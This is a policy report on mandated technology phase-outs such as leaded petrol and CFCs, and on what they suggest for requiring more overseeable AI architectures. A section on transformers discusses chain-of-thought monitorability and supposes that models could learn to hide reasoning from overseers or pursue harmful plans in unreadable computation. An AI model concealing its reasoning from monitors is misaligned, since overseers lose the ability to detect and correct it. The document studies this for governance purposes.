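# Lessons from mandated technology phase-outs for steering AI toward safer architectures

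## What a phase-out is, and what a safer AI architecture could mean

A phase-out is a scheduled end to the use of a technology, required by law or by an institution. Governments have used phase-outs to remove leaded petrol, ozone-depleting chemicals and single-hull oil tankers, with more mixed results for asbestos. The requirement usually comes from a legislature or a treaty, but a standards body can also impose one if the industry has to follow its rules. Similar requirements might push AI developers toward designs that are easier to oversee. Whether they would depends on what made the earlier phase-outs work and whether the same conditions hold for AI.

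In *Phase-out*, Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues review 870 publications on phase-outs, going back to 1970. They define a phase-out as a policy that ends a specific technology, substance or process in steps because it harms people outside the transaction. Of these publications, 61% covered phase-outs of substances such as lead and flame retardants, and 31% covered phase-outs of technologies such as nuclear plants and light bulbs. *From terminating to transforming* (Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2021) also counts voluntary moves, such as some carmakers' efforts to give up combustion engines. A voluntary promise is weaker because the company that made it can drop it.

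A phase-down is a required reduction that stops short of zero. Countries are now phasing down refrigerants called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) under the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Developed countries must cut production and consumption by 85% by 2036. Developing countries must cut them by 80% by 2045 or 85% by 2047, depending on their group, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). A phase-down can become a phase-out. The Montreal Protocol's members at first agreed only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) over 12 years and later cut it to zero, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026).

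### The tools

| Tool | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with a date | Sale or use must stop by a set day | The European Union outlawed bare battery cages for laying hens from 2012 |
| Design standard | Makers must build the product in a stated way | Large oil tankers must have two hulls |
| Performance standard | Makers must reach a stated result, by whatever design they like | Rules on light per watt that ordinary filament bulbs could not meet |
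| Tax | The hazardous product costs more | Ireland's 2002 levy on plastic bags |
| Tradable permits | The government caps the total, and firms buy and sell shares of it | US power plants have traded sulphur dioxide allowances since 1995 |
| Procurement | A big buyer, often the state, stops buying the old product | A 1993 US order told federal agencies to favour substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals |
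| Essential-use exemption | A regulator lets a banned use go on for a while because no substitute is ready | CFC asthma inhalers stayed legal after most other CFC products had gone |
| Trade measure | Countries restrict trade with those outside the rule | Members of the Montreal Protocol may not buy CFCs from non-members |

The light bulb example shows how a performance standard can work as a ban without naming a technology. Such a standard also allows designs the regulator never thought of, but someone has to be able to measure the result. A design standard is easier to check, because the inspector only has to look at how the maker built the product, but it writes one solution into law.

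Most phase-outs have relied on legal requirements. Among the 443 papers that discussed policy tools, Trencher and colleagues found that regulations, treaties and mandatory standards were the dominant type throughout. Their share dipped in the 1990s, when market-based policy was in fashion, and has stayed at around half since about 2000. Planning tools such as targets and timelines were used more in phase-outs of technologies than in phase-outs of substances. The literature has little evidence on which tools work better than others, so policymakers can't simply pick the best one and apply it to AI. The review also found that rules aimed at a single industry tend to meet concentrated, well-organised opposition, which may matter for AI because a handful of companies build the leading models.

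### Why technologies outstay their welcome

A hazardous technology can stay in use long after a better one appears. Economists call this lock-in, and it happens because past investment makes the old technology costly to abandon.

Railway track is a good example. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches to the horse-drawn coal carts of a few mines near Newcastle. George Stephenson, the engineer behind the early railways, had worked with that gauge and kept it. Engineers since then have mostly preferred a wider gauge, but over half the world's railway routes use Stephenson's.

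Part of the reason is sunk investment. A railway has already paid for its old equipment, so running it costs less than buying new. Puffert calls this the most trivial cause, because it ends when the equipment wears out, and none of the original track is still in use. The need for compatibility lasts longer, because track and wheels wear out at different times and each replacement has to fit whatever remains. Neighbouring railways also want trains to run through without stopping, so a company that changes alone loses traffic.

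Trained staff can have the same effect. The economist Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard won because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices then bought the machines typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY too. His critics Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis answered that the rival Dvorak keyboard is at most 2 to 6% more efficient, which would mean that lock-in to QWERTY has done little harm.

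The remaining cause is learning, which the economist W. Brian Arthur built into a model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He starts from the observation that many technologies improve as people use them. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved quickly once they had flown. Economists call this increasing returns: the more people adopt a technology, the more valuable it is to the next adopter.

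Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. In Puffert's version, a buyer's favourite starts out worth 10 points and the other 8, and each technology gains a point from experience for every 10 people who have adopted it. At first, everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random, like a running tally of coin tosses. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its extra points outweigh the two-point preference of people who like B, and everyone picks A from then on. The same happens in reverse if B gets that far ahead. The lead will cross one of those limits sooner or later, so one technology eventually takes the market, and which one is a matter of chance.

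The technology that wins can be the worse one. In a second version, everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 points to its first adopter and gains 1 point per 10 adoptions, while B is worth 4 and gains 3 points per 10. Every buyer picks A, so no one adopts B, even though B would have overtaken A after 30 adoptions.

In this example, delay also increases the subsidy needed to establish B. A government that wants B from the start has to make up a gap of 6 points for the first buyer. The gap closes after about 20 buyers, and the total subsidy is roughly 63 points. If the government waits until 90 people have adopted A, the gap is 15 points and takes 50 buyers to close, and the total subsidy is about 380 points. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) therefore concludes that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily undo a lock-in. Economists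 have applied the idea to the light-water reactor, the design that came to dominate nuclear power.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted Arthur's model, which assumes that nobody owns or promotes either technology. If B is better, they argued, its owner can see that, sell it below cost to early buyers and make the money back later. Puffert replies that people often can't tell in advance which technology will turn out better, and that the market may settle before they find out. Safety adds a further difficulty, because the owner can make the money back only by charging for the improvement. When a safer product mostly benefits strangers, its maker can't charge them for it. So the case for a mandatory phase-out is stronger for hazards than for keyboards.

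### Forcing a substitute, and regretting one

A substitute is a technology that does the same job as the one being phased out. Sometimes it doesn't exist yet when the law passes. A technology-forcing rule sets a requirement that no current product meets, in the expectation that industry will find a way to meet it. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within roughly five years. Nobody knew how to meet that target at an acceptable price. The deadlines slipped, but catalytic converters were on most new American cars by the 1975 model year.

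Rinscheid and colleagues warn that a phase-out without support for alternatives may not take hold, and may even be reversed, as Sweden's nuclear phase-out was. A phase-out can also replace one lock-in with another, as when Britain stopped burning coal in its power stations but remained heavily dependent on natural gas.

Regrettable substitution means replacing a hazard with something that turns out to be harmful too. The usual example is bisphenol A (BPA), a plastics ingredient that interferes with hormones. Canada, the United States and European countries banned it from baby products, and manufacturers turned to close chemical relatives such as bisphenol S and bisphenol F. According to *Development and child health in a world of synthetic chemicals*, exposure to these relatives has risen since the bans, and early data suggest that they disrupt hormones in the same way. HFCs are a milder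 case. They don't deplete the ozone layer, but according to UNEP's *Kigali*, some have thousands of times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Their use grew largely because they replaced the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol was phasing out.

The law itself can contribute to regrettable substitution. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks*, interviewed 31 people from industry, government and elsewhere, and studied the European chemicals law REACH. REACH requires more safety data as sales volumes grow. New substitutes start out at low volumes, and a chemical that sells only 1 to 10 tonnes a year may have no long-term toxicity data. When a ban hits the well-studied original, the market can move to the replacement faster than anyone can test it. Dosunmu and colleagues want stricter testing for any substitute for a restricted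 chemical, whatever its volume. Chirsir, Palm and colleagues (2024), in *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*, prefer to regulate similar chemicals as a group, so that a manufacturer can't avoid a restriction by switching from one to another.

### What an AI model's architecture is

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists of an enormous set of numbers and a recipe for calculating with them. The recipe, called the architecture, specifies which computations the model performs and how information flows between them. Most leading models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

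A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position in the text draw on the positions before it, and a second step reworks the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

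The stack has the same number of layers whether the next token is easy or hard to predict, which limits how many sequential steps of calculation the model can do before it produces a token. To answer 47 × 86 immediately, the model must do all the arithmetic in one pass through the stack. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and that 47 × 6 is 282, the next pass can start from those results, and adding them to get 4,042 is easy. The text a model writes to itself while working on a problem is called its chain of thought.

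A model can keep intermediate results in its internal numbers, but only for a limited number of steps. Later positions can look back at numbers from earlier positions, although information in a standard transformer always moves from lower layers to higher ones. To get a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, the model has to write it down as a token. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through text, which an overseer can read. Researchers use the term opaque serial depth for the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through a readable step.

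An architecture that fed the numbers from its top layer straight back to the bottom layer would remove the limit on how much reasoning a model can do without writing text, so it would no longer need to put long reasoning into words. The dispute that opened in September 2026 over OpenAI's Astra is about an architecture that may make AI reasoning harder to read. One meaning of "safer architecture", then, is a design in which any plan complicated enough to be dangerous has to show up somewhere readable. This is a matter of monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as harmful intent, from what can be observed. Even a standard transformer doesn't guarantee that its reasoning will be readable. If a problem is short enough to solve in one pass through the layers, the model doesn't need the text, and what it writes may have little to do with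 how it got the answer.

A rule could target something other than architecture, such as the training method, which sets the model's numbers by showing it text and rewarding good answers. Two models with the same architecture can behave very differently after different training. A training rule might forbid developers from penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, since the penalty could teach it to hide its reasoning. An inspector would need training records to check compliance, because the finished model may show little trace of the penalty.

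A rule could also require safeguards around the finished model, such as a second program that reads the chain of thought and stops the model when something looks wrong. A company can quickly add or remove a safeguard like that. The architecture is much harder to change, because developers settle it before the main training run and a big change usually means training again. This brings all the problems of lock-in, but it also gives an inspector with access to the code something fairly definite to check. A rule that banned only one specific design would run into the BPA problem, since a developer could switch to a similar design that the rule doesn't cover and nobody has tested.

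### Measured harm and forecast harm

The main doubt about applying these lessons to AI is that much of the harm at issue is a forecast. By the time governments acted on lead and asbestos, doctors could measure the lead in children's blood and count the asbestos workers with cancer. With AI, the fear is that a future model will pursue something harmful in reasoning that nobody can read, and regulators can't measure that harm before it happens.

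Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology's design is easy to change, but its harms are hard to see, and by the time they are clear the design is expensive to change. Arthur's model shows in numbers how changing the design becomes more expensive.

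Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded none is a perfect match. Nuclear-style controls might suit AI if it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical things that inspectors can track. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer thinks genetic engineering is the better guide. Vermeer is pessimistic about controlling things that aren't physical, because US export controls on encryption failed to stop the software and the knowledge from spreading. An architecture isn't physical either, although the data centres used to train large models are.

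The genetic engineering case is the most relevant to forecast harm. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared that modified microbes might cause cancer, though no one had yet been hurt. University and industry laboratories observed the pause until scientists had agreed on safety rules, which they largely did at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. So forecast harm can be enough to make researchers pause their work. But the group was small, the questions were narrow and technical, and the researchers broadly agreed that the risk was real. Vermeer saw no such agreement about AI in 2024, and points out that many of the people who had called for a pause in AI development the year before ignored it themselves. Vermeer thinks speculative or ambiguous risks are unlikely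 to produce a strong consensus.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas is somewhat more hopeful in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on restraint, the decision to hold back a technology indefinitely. It lists a surprising number of cases. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. They also gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft and radiological "death dust". English inventors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas thinks we undercount such cases because a weapon that nobody built gets little mention in histories, and people later assume it would never have worked.

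Some of these examples are weak evidence of deliberate policy, as Maas partly concedes. Governments dropped some projects because of cost or infighting, and the motives are often hard to separate. Maas also names features that seem to have made restraint easier: a long development period with no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. AI has these features only weakly or not at all.

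The missing features count most against stopping AI altogether. A profitable industry has little reason to give up its product. A rule about architecture would only require developers to build the product differently, and they could keep most of their profits if a safer design did the same job at a similar cost.

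## Leaded petrol: a tightening limit with tradable credits

Tetraethyl lead is a petrol additive that prevents knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early in an engine. Fuel that resists knocking has a high octane rating and lets engines run at higher compression, which gives more power. According to the review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, virtually every country was adding lead to its petrol by the 1970s and 1980s. US regulators phased it out over about two decades by tightening a limit on lead in steps and letting refineries trade credits. The last country stopped using leaded petrol in 2021, although substitutes had been available all along.

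### How lead got into petrol

*Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) traces the additive to a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, where Thomas Midgley's team discovered its effect in December 1921. Engineers already knew of other ways to prevent knocking, including alcohol, and lead wasn't the best of them technically. But it was cheap, at a penny per gallon of petrol treated. Midgley calculated in 1923 that the company could capture a fifth of the American petrol market and earn about $36 million a year.

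The company started selling leaded petrol in February 1923 without any safety research, although scientists at Yale, Harvard and MIT had warned it about lead poisoning. By the autumn of 1924, seven workers had died at General Motors and DuPont plants. Then five more died within a week at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, after hallucinations and fits of violence. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

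The companies argued at a federal conference in May 1925 that they had no alternative to the additive. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, conceded that alcohols and some other compounds also prevented knocking, but said they wouldn't work for most of the fuel supply. The Public Health Service concluded in 1926 that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat to the public, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained it. In a 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be almost universal before the public noticed.

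Everyone agreed that large doses of lead could kill, but the effects of small doses over many years were disputed, and the industry paid for most of the research on them. Its leading scientist was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl Corporation's medical adviser, who ran an industry-funded laboratory in Cincinnati. Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the human body, that people excrete about as much as they absorb, and that it does no harm below a fairly high threshold. He cited Mexican villagers who lived far from any traffic and still had lead in their bodies, but they had been exposed to lead by eating from lead-glazed pottery.

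The geochemist Clair Patterson attacked this reasoning in 1965. He had needed an exceptionally clean laboratory to measure the age of the Earth from lead isotopes, and had found lead contamination nearly everywhere. He estimated that Americans carried around 100 times the natural amount. Kehoe had shown that lead was common and had taken that to mean it was natural. In 1979, after the government had already acted, the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman added evidence of harm at ordinary exposures. He measured lead in the baby teeth of Massachusetts schoolchildren and found that those with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least.

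### Catalytic converters and the first limits

The American phase-down began largely because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were adopting to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970. Concern about poisoning played little part. In January 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules to make unleaded petrol available. Most filling stations had to sell it from July 1974, and cars with converters needed a filler inlet that fitted only the unleaded nozzle (Newell and Rogers, 2003, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*).

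Compatibility helped to push leaded petrol out, whereas it had kept Stephenson's railway gauge in place. Every new car needed unleaded petrol, so demand for lead shrank as drivers scrapped their old cars. Newell and Rogers attribute most of the eventual decline to this turnover. They credit the limits on refineries with about 36% of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons of lead. The limits mattered mainly because they sped up the decline. By 1981, lead use had fallen to a level that turnover alone would have reached around 1987.

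Those limits came from a second set of rules, which the EPA issued in November 1973 to protect health. The rules required refineries to reduce lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon of petrol. Leaded petrol contained about 3 grams per gallon in 1970. Lawsuits and later adjustments delayed the limits until 1979, and small refineries got looser limits.

| From | Limit | Flexibility for refineries |
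|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 grams per gallon, averaged over leaded and unleaded petrol | Could meet the average by making more unleaded |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol | Could trade credits |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per gallon of leaded petrol | Could trade credits, and save them during 1985 |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol | Could use or buy saved credits until the end of 1987 |
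| January 1988 | 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol | None |
| January 1996 | No lead additives in fuel for road vehicles | None |

The new limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon was higher than the old limit of 0.5, but it applied only to leaded petrol, while the old one was an average over all the petrol a refinery sold. Under the old limit, a refinery that sold half its petrol unleaded could put 1 gram in each leaded gallon, and one that sold three-quarters unleaded could put in 2 grams. This encouraged refineries to make unleaded petrol, but it would also have allowed them to keep using the same total amount of lead as leaded sales shrank.

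### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

Ethyl and other companies challenged the health rules in court, and a three-judge panel struck them down in December 1974. The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the rules by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The decision is relevant to AI because it concerns how much proof a regulator needs before acting against a harm that is still uncertain.

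The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The companies argued that this required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm, but the majority of the court disagreed. A hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a law against endangerment must allow the government to act before anyone gets hurt. The judges also refused to set a fixed probability threshold. Danger depends on the likelihood and severity of a harm, so a smaller chance of a worse harm can be enough. The EPA had found a "significant risk" of widespread lead poisoning, and the court accepted that finding.

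The companies also wanted proof that lead from petrol was dangerous by itself. People absorb lead from food, old paint and air, and it all adds up in the blood. Suppose food gives someone 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and air adds another 30. By the court's figures, neither amount is a threat alone, but the total of 60 is. If the EPA had to judge each source separately, it could hardly regulate any of them. The majority compared this to asking how much harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has already swallowed fourteen.

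The D.C. Circuit explained why waiting for certainty wouldn't work. The feared effects might take a lifetime to appear, and heavy traffic emissions had existed for only 15 to 20 years. Everyone breathed the lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and dosing people experimentally would be unethical. The court therefore allowed the EPA to draw conclusions from "suspected, but not completely substantiated, relationships between facts", but not to act on "hunches or wild guesses".

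The ruling is a good precedent for acting on forecast harm, but it has limits. The companies barely disputed that lead is toxic at high doses, that people can absorb it from the air, or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. The uncertainty was about how much damage the airborne lead did, and regulators know much less about the danger from hidden AI reasoning than the agency knew about lead. The court was also applying a law that Congress had worded to allow precaution. It gave "great deference" to the agency's reading of that law, but in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. An AI regulator would probably need its power to act on risk written clearly into law.

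### How refineries traded lead

The industry kept fighting after it lost in court. EDF (2011), a campaign group that supported the phase-down, lists attempts to reverse it in 1978, 1982 and 1985. The 1982 attempt nearly succeeded. The Reagan administration had promised to cut regulation, and small refineries were struggling to meet the limits because they lacked the equipment to raise octane without lead.

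But several large refiners had already bought that equipment. If the government dropped the limits, their money would be wasted and competitors who had done less would benefit. The large refiners therefore wanted the government to keep the rules and end the exemptions for small refineries. New health evidence also made it embarrassing for the government to back down. Trading let small refineries buy credits from large ones instead of building new equipment. *Leading the Charge* argues that this relief mattered more than the efficiency savings, because it let the administration keep the regulation.

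Suppose a large and a small refinery each make 10 million gallons of leaded petrol in one quarter of 1984. The limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, so each may use 11 million grams. The large refinery can cut lead for half a cent per gram, and the small one for 3 cents.

- **Without trading**, both make petrol with 1.1 grams per gallon. To get down to that level from 1.4 grams, the small refinery has to remove 3 million grams, which costs it $90,000.
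- **With trading**, the large refinery goes down to 0.8 grams per gallon. The extra cut costs it $15,000 and leaves it with 3 million grams of unused allowance. It sells these to the small refinery at 1 cent a gram, for $30,000, and the small refinery stays at 1.4 grams.

The two refineries still use 22 million grams between them. The large one gains $15,000 and the small one saves $60,000.

Banking, or saving credits for later, worked in a similar way. Suppose that in the spring of 1985, with the limit still at 1.1 grams per gallon, the large refinery makes its 10 million gallons with 0.6 grams per gallon and banks the 5 million grams it didn't use. In 1986 the limit drops to 0.1 grams, which gives the small refinery only 1 million grams a quarter, and its new equipment won't be ready until July. The small refinery buys the banked credits for $200,000, or 4 cents a gram, and makes petrol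 with 0.35 grams per gallon for two quarters. The total amount of lead is the same as without banking, but more of the reduction happens in 1985.

Refineries traded and banked lead credits heavily. According to Newell and Rogers, traded credits grew from about 7% of all lead used in 1983 to over half by mid-1987. The EPA had expected refineries to bank up to 9.1 billion grams, but they banked 10.6 billion. The EPA had also estimated that banking would save them up to $226 million, which was probably too low.

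The credit system also attracted unexpected participants and fraud. Credits were based on lead per gallon, so anyone could earn them by diluting leaded petrol. A filling station with 100,000 gallons of petrol at 1.1 grams of lead per gallon could mix in 10,000 gallons of alcohol. It was then allowed 121,000 grams of lead but had only 110,000, so it could sell credits for the remaining 11,000 grams without having removed any lead. By early 1986, about 600 of these blenders were reporting to the EPA alongside some 250 ordinary refineries, and the blenders' reports were full of errors. Some firms claimed credits for petrol they had never made, and false credits could be resold several times before the EPA found them. The agency started auditing in 1985, and in 1987 alone it proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

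The EPA could enforce the limit because it could compare each refinery's reported lead use with the sales records of the few companies that made the additive. It had no equally good check on petrol volumes, and more of its cases involved false volume figures than false lead figures. Lead was easy to trade because a gram does about the same harm whichever refinery adds it, a condition that credits for AI would also have to meet.

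### What the limits made refineries build

Refineries could replace lead with isomerization, which raises the fuel's octane by rearranging its molecules. The process was new in the early 1970s, and refineries installed it almost entirely for this purpose, so its spread is a good measure of how they responded to the rules. *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (Kerr and Newell, 2001) tracked 378 American refineries, nearly the whole industry, from 1971 to 1995.

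Kerr and Newell used a duration model, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients survive, to estimate the chance that a refinery without an isomerization unit will install one in a given year. The formula is h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βX), where h₀ is a baseline chance common to all refineries, X stands for conditions such as the refinery's size and the strictness of the lead limit, and β measures how much each condition matters. They put strictness on a scale that runs from no regulation in 1970 to almost no lead in 1995. Each tenth of that scale raised the chance of installation by about 40%, enough to account for virtually all the isomerization units installed.

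To find the effect of trading, the study compared years when refineries had flexibility with years when each had to meet its own limit. Costs weren't known for every refinery, so it used size, existing equipment and records of who had sold credits in 1983 to predict which ones could cut lead cheaply. Under individual limits, refineries with more advanced equipment were about six times more likely to install isomerization than simple ones. In the flexible years the gap was much wider, and high-cost refineries were much less likely to install it. Economists would expect this pattern, since trading lets firms that can cut lead cheaply invest and sell credits while the others buy them.

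The result for strictness is convincing, but the one for trading is weaker. Only 63 refineries installed the equipment, and the years with flexible rules also differed from the others in other ways. Newell and Rogers also point out that the study didn't test whether trading increased adoption overall. A uniform limit might have led to more adoption, at a higher cost, because every refinery would have had to comply by itself.

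### The case for the 1985 cut

By 1984 lead use was falling more slowly than the EPA had predicted. A survey had found that about 16% of cars that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, which was about 7 cents a gallon cheaper. Studies had also linked lead in petrol to lead in blood. Both rose in summer, when people drove more, and they fell together over the years. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), the EPA's economic analysis, attributes about half of the lead in Americans' blood in the 1970s to petrol.

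The agency decided to cut the limit from 1.1 to 0.1 grams per gallon within a year. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that this would cost refineries $608 million in 1986, in 1983 dollars. The cut would keep 172,000 children below the level of blood lead at which doctors recommended follow-up, saving $900 per child in medical care and $2,600 in extra schooling, or about $600 million in total. Drivers would save another $1.1 billion on maintenance and fuel, because lead corrodes engines and exhausts. Cleaner exhaust from working catalytic converters would add $222 million in benefits. Total benefits would be $1.9 billion, about three times the cost.

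A further $5.9 billion came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, mainly through about 5,000 fewer deaths a year. The EPA didn't rely on that figure because the studies behind it were so new. The rule easily passed the cost-benefit test without it, which makes the case for the rule fairly robust. Some later research has reduced the estimated benefits of removing lead. Resources' *Measuring the Benefits of Reduced Exposure to Lead* reports that economists had probably overstated how much a higher IQ raises earnings. The newer figures reduce the estimated gain from lower lead exposure between the 1970s and the 1990s from $110–320 billion to $70–150 billion for each year's births, which is still large compared with the cost.

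The EPA kept the limit above zero because some older engines seemed to need a little lead to protect their valves. According to *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by the GAO, the congressional audit office, the EPA had concluded from three studies that 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon was enough. The 1996 ban removed the remaining lead.

### MTBE and aromatics

When refiners removed lead, they had to replace the octane it had provided. Newell and Rogers estimate that in the final phase isomerization supplied about 40% of the replacement, other refinery processes supplied most of another 30%, and additives supplied the remaining third. The best known additive was MTBE, which refiners make from methanol. Its use grew further after 1990, when Congress required petrol in the most polluted cities to contain oxygen, which MTBE supplies.

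MTBE dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly. When underground tanks at filling stations leaked, the MTBE spread further than the rest of the petrol, and tiny amounts made water taste of turpentine. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, had to close wells that supplied about half its drinking water. California and New York banned MTBE from 2004, and American refiners largely replaced it with ethanol in 2006. MTBE was a regrettable substitute for lead, though going back to lead would have been worse. Evidence that MTBE harms people at the levels usually found in water is weak.

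The Clean Air Act required the EPA, before prohibiting a fuel additive, to find that whatever replaced it would not produce equally or more dangerous emissions. But MTBE did most of its damage by leaking out of tanks, which a test of emissions would miss. The D.C. Circuit also noted that the requirement applied only to prohibitions, and the 1973 rules merely reduced lead. Such a safeguard should cover every way a substitute could do harm and apply to phase-downs as well as bans.

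Aromatics raised a different problem. These high-octane compounds occur naturally in petrol, and refineries can make more of them, but one of them, benzene, causes leukaemia. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes how Octel, a British maker of lead additives, used this to defend its product in New Zealand newspaper advertisements that likened high-octane unleaded petrol to asbestos and cigarettes. The energy minister began to waver in late 1994, but New Zealand ended leaded petrol in 1996. The concern about benzene was real, but it was a poor argument for keeping lead, because regulators could limit benzene separately, as the United States did from 1995, and working catalytic converters destroy much of it.

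### Why the last country took until 2021

Most rich countries had stopped using leaded petrol in cars by 2000, and China and India stopped that year. In 2002 nearly all other developing countries still sold it. UNEP then helped set up the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, which brought together governments, oil and car companies and campaign groups. The partnership couldn't force anyone to act, so it relied on technical advice, blood tests and publicity. Sub-Saharan Africa had phased out leaded petrol by January 2006. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021.

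Old refineries caused part of the delay. A country that imported its petrol could order unleaded, but one with its own old refineries had to pay to upgrade them. Many of those refineries belonged to the state, so the government would have been regulating itself. Poorer countries also had fewer cars with catalytic converters, so they lacked the pressure that had started the American phase-down. They had no equivalent of the fund that helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol.

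Drivers also worried that unleaded petrol would ruin older engines, although there was good evidence against this by the 1980s. Schwartz and colleagues describe a US Army trial in the mid-1970s that switched many kinds of vehicle to unleaded petrol and detected no increase in valve problems.

The remaining suppliers had a strong incentive to prolong sales. Octel, by then renamed Innospec, pleaded guilty in American and British courts in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying its additive. It had also paid to ensure that a rival product failed a field test in Iraq. As rich countries left the market, the business came to depend on countries less able to resist such corruption.

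### Leaded aviation fuel

Small aircraft with piston engines still use leaded petrol, which the 1996 ban prohibited only in road vehicles. Their standard fuel, 100LL, contains up to about 2.1 grams of lead per gallon, more than 20 times the 1986 limit for cars. These aircraft produce about 70% of the lead now emitted into the air in the United States.

Small aircraft are harder to switch to unleaded petrol. Many need very high-octane fuel to prevent knocking, which can destroy an engine in flight, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve any new fuel. The market is also tiny, which gives refiners little reason to develop one. Many small aircraft could use existing unleaded fuels with less octane, but the aircraft that need more octane burn most of the petrol, and few airports want to pay for a second tank.

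The EPA formally found in October 2023 that lead from aircraft endangers public health. The finding obliges the agency to set emission standards for the engines but doesn't ban the fuel. But in 2024 Congress required airports that sold leaded fuel in 2022 to keep it available until the end of 2030, unless they can offer an unleaded fuel that meets an industry standard and has FAA approval for nearly all piston aircraft. California will ban sales of leaded aviation fuel from 2031. In the European Union, companies have needed special permission to use tetraethyl lead since May 2025, an arrangement that works much like an essential-use exemption.

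One candidate, G100UL, received FAA approval for almost every piston aircraft in 2022. Some owners have since reported damaged paint and leaking fuel tanks, and the maker disputes that its fuel is to blame. Campaigners asked a California court to order suppliers to sell it under an earlier settlement. The judge refused in March 2025 because the fuel wasn't yet commercially available in the sense the settlement required.

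## Ozone-depleting chemicals: the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, and to clean circuit boards. When they escape, they rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and their chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that controls CFCs and similar chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty, reports that these countries have together phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

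When governments agreed to limit ozone-depleting chemicals, industry had some substitutes and knew which chemicals might become others, but most of the work of turning those into usable products came afterward. Existing substitutes, which people often cite as the reason for the protocol's success, therefore only partly explain it.

### From a prediction to a treaty

CFCs began as a safety measure. Refrigerators in the 1920s used toxic or flammable gases, and in 1928 Thomas Midgley identified CFCs as a replacement. They don't burn or corrode, and they are barely toxic. But they are so stable that they survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, which made them a regrettable substitute, though nobody knew this until 1974.

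In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs would destroy ozone. They predicted this from chemistry, as nobody had yet measured any loss. They called for a ban on CFC hairsprays and deodorants, because these aerosols then caused about half of the damaging emissions. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), some of whom had helped to run the phase-out, describe the industry's response as vicious in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. Manufacturers bought full-page advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine reportedly suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

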